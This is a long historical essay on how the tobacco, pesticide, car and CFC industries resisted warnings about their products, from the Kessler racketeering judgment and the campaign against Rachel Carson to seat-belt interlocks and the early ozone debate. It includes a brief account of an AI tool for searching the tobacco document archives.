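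Smokers' purchases suggest that they were more worried than their answers imply. Filter cigarettes made up less than 2 per cent of American sales in 1952 and about half by 1960. Many smokers apparently hoped to keep smoking with less danger, and some doctors encouraged that hope. Alton Ochsner, a surgeon who had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1930s, told TIME that smoking might be harmless if someone could find the cancer-causing agent and remove it.

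Sales figures can't show, however, whether smokers switched to filters out of fear or because of taste, fashion or heavy advertising. Nor do they prove that the companies privately believed smoking was dangerous, since a firm can sell reassurance to nervous customers whatever it believes. But filters did let the companies profit from a worry they publicly called unfounded. Smokers who switched could also feel that they had responded to the warning, and might then have been less likely to quit.

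### The judgment of 2006

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that was originally written for organised crime and covers groups who commit fraud together over a long period. The US Department of Justice (2005) argued that the companies had formed such a group in 1953, the year of the Plaza meeting. The companies denied ever forming one.

In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with the government in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. She found that the companies had coordinated their research, marketing and public relations to deceive Americans. They had falsely denied that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that they manipulated how much of it smokers received. They had also played down the harm from second-hand smoke and marketed "light" and "low tar" cigarettes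 as less dangerous when they knew otherwise. Her opinion ran to 1,742 pages, and she called the evidence "overwhelming", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop using words such as "light". She also disbanded several of the industry's associations, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. She did not make the companies pay for a $10 billion programme to help smokers quit, which the government had wanted. An earlier appeal ruling had limited her to orders that would prevent future fraud. She exempted the Liggett Group from the orders, as CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported. After about forty years of the joint campaign, Liggett had broken with the other companies in the 1990s and admitted that smoking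 causes cancer.

An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. The findings deserve considerable weight because the companies' lawyers could challenge the documents and witnesses. But this was a civil case, so the government had to show only that its account was more likely than not. A finding that companies deceived the public for decades also doesn't show what each executive believed at the beginning.

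### How the archives opened

Outsiders can read the companies' plans mainly because of lawsuits. Researchers published the first study based on internal tobacco documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. A lawsuit by Minnesota then made millions of pages public, and Kessler ordered the companies to keep releasing documents from American smoking cases for another 15 years.

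A 1989 planning document for a large British-based manufacturer shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary limits on marketing didn't work. They promoted them anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. Their programmes to discourage young people from smoking served a similar purpose, and researchers found that these programmes either had no effect or increased smoking.

The archive is incomplete, though. In 2004 the court partly granted the government's request to penalise Philip Morris over lost evidence, and found eleven senior executives and officers at fault, according to the US Department of Justice. Lawyers also chose which papers to demand and which to withhold as confidential legal advice. A topic's absence from the files therefore doesn't show that nobody discussed it.

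The archive is also too large for anyone to read. One library at the University of California, San Francisco, holds about 150 million pages. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a research tool that uses Anthropic's Claude language model to search this library together with collections on chemicals and other products. Users choose a set of documents, and the model may base claims about the evidence only on those. It labels anything that comes from its training or its own interpretation, and a separate program with no language model checks every quotation against the scanned text.

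Researchers tried INDRA on documents about the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of sixteen conferences between 1975 and 1988 at which the Tobacco Institute taught employees and allies how to talk about smoking. A search returned 2,936 documents, which they reduced to 430 by removing duplicates, very large files and papers from after the college closed. They used INDRA to identify attendees, including many lawyers, tobacco wholesalers and staff from a company that made material for filters. They also found examples of what speakers taught about cancer, such as the claim that the link between smoking and health was still an open question.

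This makes it much faster to trace an argument from one company or industry to another, which researchers otherwise do archive by archive. The evidence that INDRA is reliable is still preliminary and comes from its makers, who report that it produces fewer invented or unsupported claims than the same kind of model without the safeguards. Proctor has also testified against cigarette companies in court, so it would be useful for people with no stake in the litigation to repeat the tests.

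An accurately quoted document can still be untrue. Akselrad and Proctor warn that some employees wrote memos with a future lawsuit in mind, and a model that takes those memos literally will repeat what the writers wanted a court to believe. Other things were never written down. Walker Merryman, who ran the college, told the last class not to repeat elsewhere what they said and heard there.

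## Pesticides after Silent Spring: makers and farmers against one author

Unlike cigarette makers, pesticide makers could claim that people would go hungry without their product. They could also point to better harvests and lower rates of disease when Rachel Carson criticised the way people used insecticides. Carson had a master's degree in zoology, had worked as a biologist for the federal government, and had written three bestsellers about the sea. The *New Yorker* printed the first extract from her new book on 16 June 1962, and the whole book came out that September.

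### What Carson claimed

Carson (1962) wrote in *Silent Spring*, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." She objected that people who knew little about these poisons were spreading them indiscriminately, exposing the public without its consent and often without its knowledge. She also argued that hardly anyone had first studied their effects on soil, water, wildlife and people. She wanted the public to have the facts and then decide what risks to take. Even The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson*, which calls her arguments seriously flawed, accepts that she did not seek a total ban.

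Clear Lake in California was one of Rachel Carson's best examples of a tiny dose doing great harm. To get rid of gnats, people treated the lake with a very weak concentration of DDD, a close relative of the insecticide DDT. Plankton accumulated about 5 parts per million, plant-eating fish 40 to 300, and one predatory fish 2,500. Grebes, which ate the fish, fell from more than 1,000 nesting pairs to about 30. Shortly after the last treatment, the water contained no trace of DDD, so testing only the water would not have revealed the problem.

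Carson opened *Silent Spring* with a fable about a town where pesticides had silenced the birds. The fable helped her reach ordinary readers, but it also annoyed many scientists and was easy to parody.

### The campaign against her

Velsicol, the only maker of the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, tried to stop the publication of *Silent Spring*. Its general counsel, Louis McLean, sent the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, a five-page registered letter suggesting that it reconsider, according to Dissent's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring*. The company hinted that Carson might belong to a conspiracy to reduce Western food supplies to communist levels. It also threatened to sue the *New Yorker* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring Part 2*, 2007). Houghton Mifflin refused to back down, but Time's *Sept. 27, 1962* reports that the publisher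 asked a toxicologist to recheck Carson's facts before shipping the book. Velsicol's threat may therefore have reduced the number of errors her critics could find.

In October Monsanto, another chemical company, distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of Carson's fable. In the parody, famine and disease ravage a world that has banned chemical pesticides. Carson had not proposed such a ban.

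The makers also acted together through their trade body, the National Agricultural Chemicals Association, which hired a public relations firm. The association warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising. It also supported a brochure called "How to Answer Rachel Carson". Krupke and colleagues put the cost of the campaign at more than $250,000, and *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* gives much the same figure. Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*, gives $25,000, which may be missing a zero. Because farmers treated only 15 per cent of the country's planted land, the association called sales prospects promising, and it does not seem to have feared for its market.

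Robert White-Stevens of American Cyanamid became the industry's main spokesman. On 3 April 1963 he told viewers of a CBS documentary that if people faithfully followed Carson's teachings, "we would return to the Dark Ages". Carson, who was being treated for cancer, came across as calm and reasonable beside him. White-Stevens also used an annual Christmas bird count to claim that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 per cent in two decades. According to Stoll, scientists quickly refuted this claim when it appeared in a scientific journal in 1964.

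Other critics focused on Carson herself. Ezra Taft Benson, a former secretary of agriculture, wrote privately to former President Eisenhower that she was "probably a communist", and wondered why a "spinster" worried so much about genetics. *Time*'s reviewer called her case "hysterically overemphatic". Two influential nutritionists, William Darby and Fredrick Stare, wrote scathing reviews that questioned her standing as a scientist. The Nutrition Foundation, backed by 54 chemical and food companies, helped distribute both reviews. It also sent thousands of officials, doctors and citizens a "Fact Kit" in which its president complained that people were promoting the book as if a scientist had written it.

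Carson told the Women's National Press Club that December that one obvious way to weaken a cause is to discredit the person who champions it. This was also easier than answering her 55 pages of references. Most readers couldn't check those references, but they could be persuaded to distrust a woman without a university post. Credentials are a reasonable thing to ask about when a subject is technical, but Carson had relevant ones, and her sex and supposed politics had no bearing on whether DDT killed robins. (General Motors later took the attack on a warner further, by having Ralph Nader investigated.)

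One of Carson's defenders pointed out in 1966 that Robert Rudd had reached the same conclusions in a book for scientists, and that her critics had largely ignored him. The defender thought this was because they couldn't attack Rudd's professional status or style. That may be part of it, but Rudd also had far fewer readers, so the companies had less reason to answer him.

The campaign did not stop people from buying the book, which stayed on the bestseller list for 31 months. The book did not turn the public against insecticides either, at least at first. The Entomological Society of America, the professional body for insect scientists, compared surveys from 1962 and 1963 and found no statistical change in how people saw the need for insecticides. The society had an interest in that result, but someone could agree with everything Carson wrote and still want farmers to control insects.

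### Farmers and the Department of Agriculture

Farmers had their own reasons to dislike the book. Time's *Pesticides* reported a 20-year study that found cotton yields would fall by 40 per cent without pesticides, and said that many kinds of fruit and vegetables would be impossible to grow. Both claims assume no spraying at all, which Carson didn't propose, but they help explain why a farmer might see a call for restraint as a threat to his income.

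Shoppers had also become used to fruit without blemishes, so a farmer who sprayed less than his neighbours might have had trouble selling his apples. Linda Lear, Carson's biographer, thinks Carson failed to appreciate that farmers could hardly risk giving up cheap, effective chemicals to experiment with other methods. The record of those methods supports Lear. Since 1888 the Department of Agriculture had imported more than 500 species that destroy insects, and only about 36 had been even partly successful.

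Persistence, the property that worried Carson most, was useful to farmers. According to *The Pest-Ridden Spring* (1963), Parke Brinkley, the trade association's president, told a Senate committee that farmers needed only small, infrequent applications of long-lasting insecticides such as DDT. Chemicals that broke down quickly had to be sprayed repeatedly, which cost more.

Farmers had also seen a health warning hurt sales. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the federal health secretary announced that a weedkiller known to cause thyroid cancer in rats had contaminated some cranberries. Few people bought cranberries that year, and growers, presumably including those whose own fruit was clean, suffered huge losses.

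Carson aimed her harshest words at officials and entomologists, but she also criticised how many farmers made their living, describing the planting of huge areas with a single crop as agriculture "as an engineer might conceive it to be". The farm bureaus of two Pennsylvania counties condemned the book, although a local reporter found that nobody he spoke to in either office had read it. We can't tell from farm organisations and trade papers how most individual farmers felt.

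Some of the people who handled pesticides did not profit from the sprayed crops. California recorded 1,100 cases of occupational illness from farm chemicals in 1959, mostly among agricultural workers. Pesticide users therefore included labourers who might have welcomed Carson's warning, but the farm bureaus did not represent them.

The Department of Agriculture both decided which pesticides companies could sell and ran large spraying programmes itself. Carson called its campaign against fire ants ill-conceived and thoroughly detrimental. A department spokesman first replied that the balance of nature was wonderful for people who sat back and wrote books, but that no housewife would buy wormy apples. A month later the department said it shared Carson's concern about the misuse of pesticides. According to Krupke and colleagues, it was meanwhile secretly supplying the trade association and others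 with material against her.

The department also had little power over the makers. If it refused to register a pesticide, the company could demand registration "under protest", and the law required the department to grant it. Buyers could not tell from the label that this had happened.

### How her evidence held up

After reading the extracts from *Silent Spring* in the *New Yorker*, President Kennedy asked his scientific advisers to investigate. The President's Science Advisory Committee published its findings in *Use of Pesticides* on 15 May 1963. The committee thought the country had to go on using pesticides to keep its gains in food and health, but it supported much of what Carson had written about wildlife. In areas heavily treated for elm disease, fire ants or Japanese beetles, bird mortality had approached 80 per cent. DDT sprayed on forests in New Brunswick had nearly eliminated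 a year's young salmon in one river, and did so again two years later. Some animals died in programmes that officials had carried out exactly as planned, so the industry couldn't blame all the damage on careless users.

The committee also agreed that safety testing was poor. The government had set permitted levels in food for chlordane, heptachlor, aldrin and dieldrin, although nobody had found a dose of any of them that did not affect animals.

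The evidence about people was more reassuring, at least for DDT. Volunteers who swallowed up to 35 milligrams a day for months showed no apparent ill effects over 18 months of observation. Food sold across state lines rarely exceeded the legal limits. Mitchell Zavon, a medical consultant to Shell's chemical company, told the Senate that scientists had looked for subtle long-term effects for 20 years and found none. But the committee knew of few systematic studies of people who worked with pesticides, and thought those studies too limited to predict long-term effects even for DDT. The makers of leaded petrol had also cited a lack of observed harm in 1925, when hardly anyone had examined the people most exposed.

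Stoll writes that Carson and the press took the report as a vindication. That seems fair for wildlife and testing, but much less so for human disease. Carson cited a Dutch study in which cities that took their drinking water from rivers had more cancer deaths than cities with cleaner sources such as wells, but such cities may differ in many other ways. Her two historical cases of drinking water that caused cancer involved arsenic from mines and rock, not the new synthetic chemicals. The committee reported that one feeding experiment on rats had found no evidence that DDT caused tumours, although aldrin and dieldrin had quadrupled the frequency of liver tumours in mice. In her December speech Carson went further and said that researchers had confirmed a causal link between toxins in the cells and diabetes, a conclusion the committee did not draw five months later.

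Scientists who reviewed the book mostly complained about what Carson left out. Davis, an ecologist, checked 23 of her most striking examples and figures and found the facts essentially correct, but thought she had selected them heavily and sometimes interpreted them loosely. He also criticised her for omitting the successes of pesticides in farming and public health. Another reviewer, Cole, called her selection "highly partisan", but argued that the public had until then heard only the opposite case. Carson suggested, reasonably, that industry money biased entomologists, but she never published evidence that it had changed their results.

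At least one apparent mistake weakened Carson's case. She wrote that the concentration in Clear Lake's plankton was about 25 times the highest level in the water. The committee's figure for the water was 0.02 parts per million, which makes the plankton's 5 parts per million 250 times as high.

### The route to the 1972 decision

The committee recommended an "orderly reduction" in persistent pesticides, with their elimination as the goal. It made a temporary exception for controlling insects that carry disease. Senate hearings began the day after it reported. After the industry testified, *Time* argued in *The Pest-Ridden Spring* that "intelligent controls" would do the makers and their customers little harm but that too much control would be disastrous. Congress amended the law to give safety more weight in labeling.

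Larger changes took most of a decade. In its *Report of Committee on Persistent Pesticides* (1969), the National Research Council still expected some chemical pesticides to have a place for many years. But that year an oil-well blowout off California and a fire on a polluted river in Ohio kept the environment in the news, and the first Earth Day in April 1970 put strong pressure on politicians. President Nixon's administration created the Environmental Protection Agency later in 1970. The agency took over pesticide regulation, which ended the Department of Agriculture's double role. In 1972 it cancelled most remaining uses of DDT, and it later banned or severely restricted the other five insecticides Carson had singled out, including both of Velsicol's.

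### Did the warning cause malaria deaths?

Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked at American Cyanamid, argued in 1971 that banning DDT would turn the whole world against the pesticide, wreck the campaign against malaria and cause deaths. The charge grew over the following decades. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that the ban killed more people than Hitler, and several libertarian think tanks attacked Carson in 2007, the centenary of her birth.

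The American decision can't have done this directly, because it applied only in the United States, where malaria was already rare. It also allowed public health uses and exports, so countries with malaria could still buy American DDT. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that came into force in 2004, restricts DDT but allows its use against disease-carrying insects.

Resistance did far more to limit what DDT could achieve. Spraying kills the mosquitoes that are most sensitive to a chemical, the survivors breed, and later generations become harder to kill. The President's Science Advisory Committee warned about this in 1963. Stoll writes that by the early 1970s heavy use in agriculture had made mosquitoes resistant in many places, and that the World Health Organization reluctantly stopped using DDT for that reason. Spraying against malaria also breeds resistance, so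 farming was not the only cause. But if farmers had used less DDT, as Carson wanted, it might have protected people for longer.

Stoll considers the charge against Carson easily disproved and is right about the supposed ban, but Jukes's point about prejudice is harder to dismiss. Because DDT had a bad name, some governments and donors may have abandoned it where it still worked, and people may have died as a result. Estimating how many would require knowing which programmes stopped for that reason, how resistant the local mosquitoes were and what replaced the spraying, so a count of malaria deaths after 1972 is not enough.

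## Car safety: resistance from manufacturers and from drivers

For decades after doctors began recommending seat belts, most Americans did not wear them. Unlike the farmers who objected to Carson's book, drivers had no income to protect by refusing, and the belts were for their own safety. Carmakers also resisted, and often cited their customers' indifference as the reason.

### Preventing crashes or surviving them

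In the early 1950s General Motors treated safety as a matter of preventing accidents, which it considered a job for driving instructors, the police and road engineers. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history commissioned by the US Department of Transportation, describes this as the company's settled policy. The policy had some basis, since a better dashboard can't prevent a driver from running a red light. But it didn't address what happens to people once a crash begins, which depends a great deal on the car.

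Research on that question came from aviation. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven published a paper on how people can survive falls of 50 to 150 feet, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*. He went on to study plane crashes and concluded that a vehicle should hold its passengers in place, much as packaging holds fragile goods. In 1953 his group at Cornell University began collecting data on car crashes in parts of three states, where patrolmen and doctors recorded the damage to every wrecked car and the injuries to everyone in it.

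Cornell's first results, published in December 1954, showed that people thrown from a car in a crash were more than twice as likely to be significantly injured, though many people believed that being thrown clear would save them. Violent crashes probably throw more people out, so the comparison may have exaggerated the danger of ejection itself. Ford addressed this by comparing 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 that didn't, matched for weight, speed and type of impact, and found about 60 per cent less injury with belts. The sample was small, but the result agreed with the aviation research.

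General Motors refused to help pay for Cornell's work, while Ford and Chrysler together gave $600,000. Howard Gandelot, General Motors' safety engineer, suggested that people might be opening the doors themselves to escape. In 1955 he chaired a committee of the carmakers' trade association, which concluded that recommending belts would be unethical until someone knew whether they prevented injuries or caused them. The concern about injuries was reasonable, but the committee relied on an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped the cage. Cornell had already found that belts almost never injured people in plane crashes.

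Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the association never published it. In the issue lifecycle, companies usually hold a common position until late, when laws start to threaten sales. Ford and Chrysler, two of the three biggest carmakers, split from their industry's common position before any such law was close.

### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

Ford gave all its 1956 cars stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact. For $25, buyers could add seat belts and padding on the dashboard and sun visors. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, backed the package, and the company set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, a General Motors brand and Ford's main rival, advertised power and styling.

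Chevrolet pulled ahead that winter. In late January 1956 Ford's top managers ordered the safety theme played down, and by late summer it was gone from the advertisements. Curbside Classic attributes to Henry Ford II the remark that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", though it gives no source. Many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. The experience of Nash, a smaller company, supported that conclusion. It had put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

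Ronan disputes this conclusion. Ford reported that 45 per cent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, although Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2 per cent for belts. McNamara told a House subcommittee that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. Ford's market share also rose, from 21.9 per cent in 1955 to 23.1 per cent in 1956. Chevrolet's rose faster, from 22.8 to 26.3 per cent, but General Motors had just restyled its Chevrolets and Ford had hardly changed its cars.

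So the campaign doesn't seem to have driven customers away, and some clearly wanted what it offered. But at least six in seven declined belts, even after the most prominent safety advertising the industry had run. The claim that "safety doesn't sell" was too strong, though a carmaker choosing between spending on new styling and on new safety features could reasonably have expected the styling to earn more.

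Belts were also a poor product at the time. Fitting them took two or three hours. When Consumers Union, which tests products for buyers, examined 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that General Motors offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat led to a ten-year delay and 200,000 unnecessary deaths. The death estimate depends on nearly everyone wearing a seat belt if their car had one, which is hard to believe given later experience.

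### Nader, the detectives and the 1966 law

Doctors at first asked carmakers to act voluntarily. By November 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association was calling for federal safety standards, but Congress did not pass them for another eleven years.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965, arguing that carmakers had designed danger into their products. His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, a small car with its engine at the back. He said the rear suspension on the 1960–63 models was badly engineered. The book attracted little notice at first, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose subcommittee was investigating traffic safety, called Nader to testify in February 1966.

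General Motors already faced more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair. It used a law firm to hire Vincent Gillen, a private detective who had once worked for the FBI. Time's *Investigations* printed Gillen's instructions to his agents to find out "what makes [Nader] tick", including his politics, his drinking and his sex life. The agents pretended to be vetting Nader for a job and contacted almost 60 of his friends and relatives. In the week before he testified, they followed him around Washington and into the Senate Office Building, where guards threw them out. Ribicoff complained that they had begun to look into his own private life too.

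Daugherty recounts that the company called the inquiry routine and said it wanted to know whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair. That was a fair question about a witness, but it doesn't explain why Gillen's agents asked about women and drinking.

On 22 March James Roche, the president of General Motors, told Ribicoff's subcommittee that he had not known about the investigation, and apologised. Before the hearing ended he returned and promised that the company would not investigate its critics in future. Time reported that Ribicoff told Nader, "They have put you through the mill", and said they had found nothing wrong with him. General Motors later paid Nader $425,000 to settle a lawsuit for invasion of privacy, according to Time.

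Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later in 1966, which let the federal government set binding safety rules for new cars. Nader told the Academy of Achievement that the spying helped because it outraged members of Congress. The spying also made his book a bestseller. Senators had their own reasons to be angry because General Motors had secretly pursued a Senate witness, whereas chemical companies had attacked Carson mostly in public and through the press.

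Ribicoff also asked the carmakers for every confidential message about defects that they had sent to dealers since 1960, and they agreed. Time reported that companies often recalled cars quietly, and that Chrysler had recently recalled 16,700 cars. Manufacturers' secret repairs of their own mistakes made it harder to argue that safety was up to the driver.

The scandal probably strengthened the case for a law that Congress was already considering. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Traffic safety* (1966) shows that hearings on a bill for national safety standards began on 16 March, six days before Roche apologised. Congress might still have acted without the detectives, but General Motors would have found it easier to oppose the bill.

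### The Corvair on test

Nader's complaints about the Corvair led to a federal investigation, which did not support them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, reviewed General Motors' documents and tested the car in Texas before publishing *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972). The evaluation compared a 1963 Corvair with five other cars, including a Ford Falcon, a Volkswagen and a later Corvair.

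Most cars of the time "understeered", meaning they drifted outwards when the driver went faster round a bend without turning the wheel further. In hard cornering, the Corvair changed to "oversteering" and turned in more tightly. Critics feared that drivers used to ordinary cars would react wrongly.

NHTSA found that the change happened at a sideways acceleration of 0.4 to 0.5 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The car stayed under control up to 0.6 g. According to General Motors research, drivers rarely exceed about 0.3 g, even when they swerve to avoid something. In a separate study of 10,290 observations of normal driving, sideways acceleration peaked at 0.26 g. NHTSA concluded that the Corvair was not unusually likely to go out of control or roll over, and that it handled at least as well as some other cars of its day.

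NHTSA's tests of the Corvair had weaknesses. They left out the driver's reactions, which worried the critics, and nobody had checked whether the results matched real driving. NHTSA also tested only on dry roads and had little accident data. Lamm writes in *The Flaws that Undid the Corvair* that many experts still thought the car was too likely to spin. However, NHTSA adopted most of the test suggestions made by one of Nader's associates, and three outside engineers reviewed its work.

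Nader therefore seems to have been wrong that the Corvair was unusually dangerous, though a car can be as safe as its rivals and still not be very safe. The case for seat belts and better door latches didn't depend on the Corvair, because Cornell's crash data supported it. Cornell later found that the redesigned steering wheel in Ford's 1956 cars had halved chest injuries.

### Drivers defeat the interlock

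A federal regulation of 1967 required seat belts in new cars, but in the early 1970s only 11 to 14 per cent of Americans wore them, according to the Marist Poll. Publicity campaigns made little difference. Some drivers feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, though Cornell researchers had found that only 0.2 per cent of crashes that injured someone led to fire and 0.3 per cent ended in water. Others complained that belts stained their clothes, a problem Consumers Union confirmed.

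NHTSA preferred "passive restraints", especially airbags, which protect people without their having to do anything. From January 1972 carmakers could install either passive restraints or a light and buzzer that went off for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). Drivers silenced it by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it and tucking it behind the seat.

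When airbags were delayed, the agency turned to the ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. It became compulsory on 15 August 1973 for cars of the 1974 model year, except the few with passive restraints. Observers in six metropolitan areas found that 59 per cent of drivers with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars with buzzers and 23 per cent in 1972 cars with neither device. A study of 19 cities found that 67 per cent of drivers with interlocks wore belts, but the share fell as motorists disconnected the devices.

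Drivers had some good reasons to be annoyed. Without buckling up, they couldn't start the engine even to let it idle or move the car a few feet. NHTSA had also rushed the device into use with little testing. In the one earlier study it had funded, a third of people driving rental cars with buzzers or interlocks said they would disconnect the system in their own car. A columnist in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, accepted that belts saved lives but called the interlock "overkill" and an invasion of privacy.

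After a flood of angry letters, the House voted 339 to 49 to end the seat-belt interlock requirement, according to a 1974 press report reproduced in *Ah, Yes, I Remember It Well* (2022). A law that October barred the government from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The interlock rule had lasted about fourteen months. The White House's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file of advice to President Ford, records that the National Transportation Safety Board disliked this part of the bill, but the Department of Transportation called it the best compromise available. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a short reminder, and later found that 13.1 per cent of rental-car drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without it.

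Mother Jones (1977), a left-wing magazine, blamed the carmakers, claiming that they had also used the backlash to stop the airbag. It reported that some congressional staff thought Ford had written the amendment. The staff were unnamed and the article was hostile, but the law did suit the industry, because it gave Congress 60 days to block any future rule requiring airbags. But lobbying can't explain why so many people disabled the interlocks in their own cars.

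### Carmakers campaign for belt laws

In a 1978 national survey, twice as many Americans favored automatic protection in new cars as favored measures that forced people to buckle up, such as interlocks or fines. Only a quarter said they wore seat belts all or most of the time.

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but the government might drop the requirement if states with compulsory belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The carmakers set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby for such laws. As before, they argued that safety depended on drivers and had a commercial reason to say so, but this time the evidence supported them.

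New York passed the first belt law in 1984. The states missed Dole's deadline, so the requirement stood, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 per cent of Americans. Belt use reached 75 per cent by about 2003, partly because of police campaigns and stricter enforcement in the 1990s. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy* cites an estimate that the increase in use due to belt laws saves 10,000 lives a year.

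Resistance to seat belts still shaped many state laws. In 2002, 32 states let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, a restriction unknown outside the United States, and New Hampshire had no belt law for adults. Belt use averaged 69 per cent in those 33 states and 80 per cent where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted. Part of that gap may exist because strict laws were easier to pass in states whose drivers already accepted belts.

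### Airbags and reorientation

Carmakers first met Dole's order with belts that fastened themselves, which it allowed in place of airbags. In the most popular design, a motor drew the shoulder belt along a rail above the door, but the occupant still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. People who forgot could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. General Motors attached belts to the door so that shutting it drew them around the occupant, but most people unlatched them and used them like ordinary belts. The automatic belts were awkward and unreliable, so carmakers went back to ordinary ones and added airbags. Within a few years, most new vehicles had a driver's airbag.

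Geels and Penna date the industry's reorientation to the late 1980s, when it changed its mission as well as its technology. In passages quoted in *Reorientation*, they write that managers make such a change only when regulation forces them to or they see a chance to make money. Firms usually explore a new technology while relying on the old one, then sell the new one in small markets, and only later rebuild the business around it. The few cars sold with airbags in the 1970s fit the early steps.

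Geels and Penna stress demand from buyers, but Dole's order came first and probably helped create that demand. Ford had risked money on safety in 1956 while Chevrolet spent its money on styling. After 1984 every carmaker had to pay for automatic protection, so a company that advertised its airbags was no longer alone in spending on safety. Thirty years after the interlock, the Transportation Research Board found NHTSA and the carmakers still wary of any belt technology that drivers might consider too intrusive.

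## CFCs and fossil fuels: two warnings about the atmosphere, two outcomes

From the 1970s, companies and their customers faced warnings about two hazards to the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, might thin the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas might warm the planet. Both warnings rested on theory and models, because nobody had yet measured the harm. Most of it would come decades later and fall on everyone, so no single customer or company could prevent it. They therefore had much less reason to act than a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt, who already knew what a crash could do and would be protecting himself.

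The two industries eventually responded very differently. Fourteen years after the first warning, the world's largest maker of CFCs agreed to stop making them. ExxonMobil's chief executive was still publicly disparaging climate models in 2015, 38 years after one of the company's scientists briefed its senior managers on global warming.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley of General Motors invented leaded petrol and CFCs, and DuPont made both. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies, reports that Midgley demonstrated the safety of CFCs in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle. This time he was right that the product was safe to breathe. Older refrigerants could burn or poison people, and CFCs did neither. CFCs also worked well as propellants, and by 1968 annual sales of spray cans that used them had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's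 *Scientific Research*.

The stability that made CFCs safe indoors also kept them in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would eventually go, and published their answer in June 1974:

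1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and barely dissolve in water, so neither chemistry nor rain removes them. They last for roughly 40 to 150 years and slowly drift upwards.
2. At a height of 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
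4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Steps 3 and 4 together turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom free to repeat the cycle, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Methane can interrupt the cycle by reacting with the chlorine to form hydrogen chloride, but another common reaction can release the chlorine again. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks back into the lower atmosphere.

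Molina and Rowland calculated that if production stayed at its current rate, CFCs would build up to 10 to 30 times their existing concentration. Because the gases took so long to rise to the stratosphere, any damage would keep growing for some time after people stopped using them, which was a strong reason not to wait for visible damage. But the two chemists had not measured any loss of ozone. They were unsure how fast air mixes in the stratosphere, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts with particles there.

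### DuPont's promise and the spray can

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont handled the warning. The company had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974, DuPont vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the ozone theory was speculation. Multinational Monitor compares this with Midgley's denials about lead, which seems unfair to McCarthy. Workers had already died from tetraethyl lead when Midgley washed his hands in it, whereas the ozone theory was new and untested.

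DuPont also had a new chairman, the lawyer Irving Shapiro, who thought the chemical industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental law. Under him, the company helped Congress draft a law on testing new chemicals but continued to resist rules on its own products. DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into university research on the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans.

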